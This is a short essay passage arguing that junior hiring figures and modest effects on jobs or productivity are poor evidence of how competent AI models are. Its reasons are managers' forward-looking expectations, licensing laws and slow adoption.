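Junior hiring figures aren't very good evidence of how competent today's models are. Managers decide how many beginners to hire partly by guessing what they will need in two or three years. If they expect models to do junior work by then, they may stop hiring now, even if today's models would do it badly. Hiring could recover later if models never become good enough.

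Small effects on jobs and productivity don't show that models lack understanding. Licensing laws or slow adoption could limit the economic effect of even a machine that understood its work perfectly. Many graduates now working in restaurants understand accounting or programming very well, but that understanding can have little effect on the economy if no one hires them to use it.
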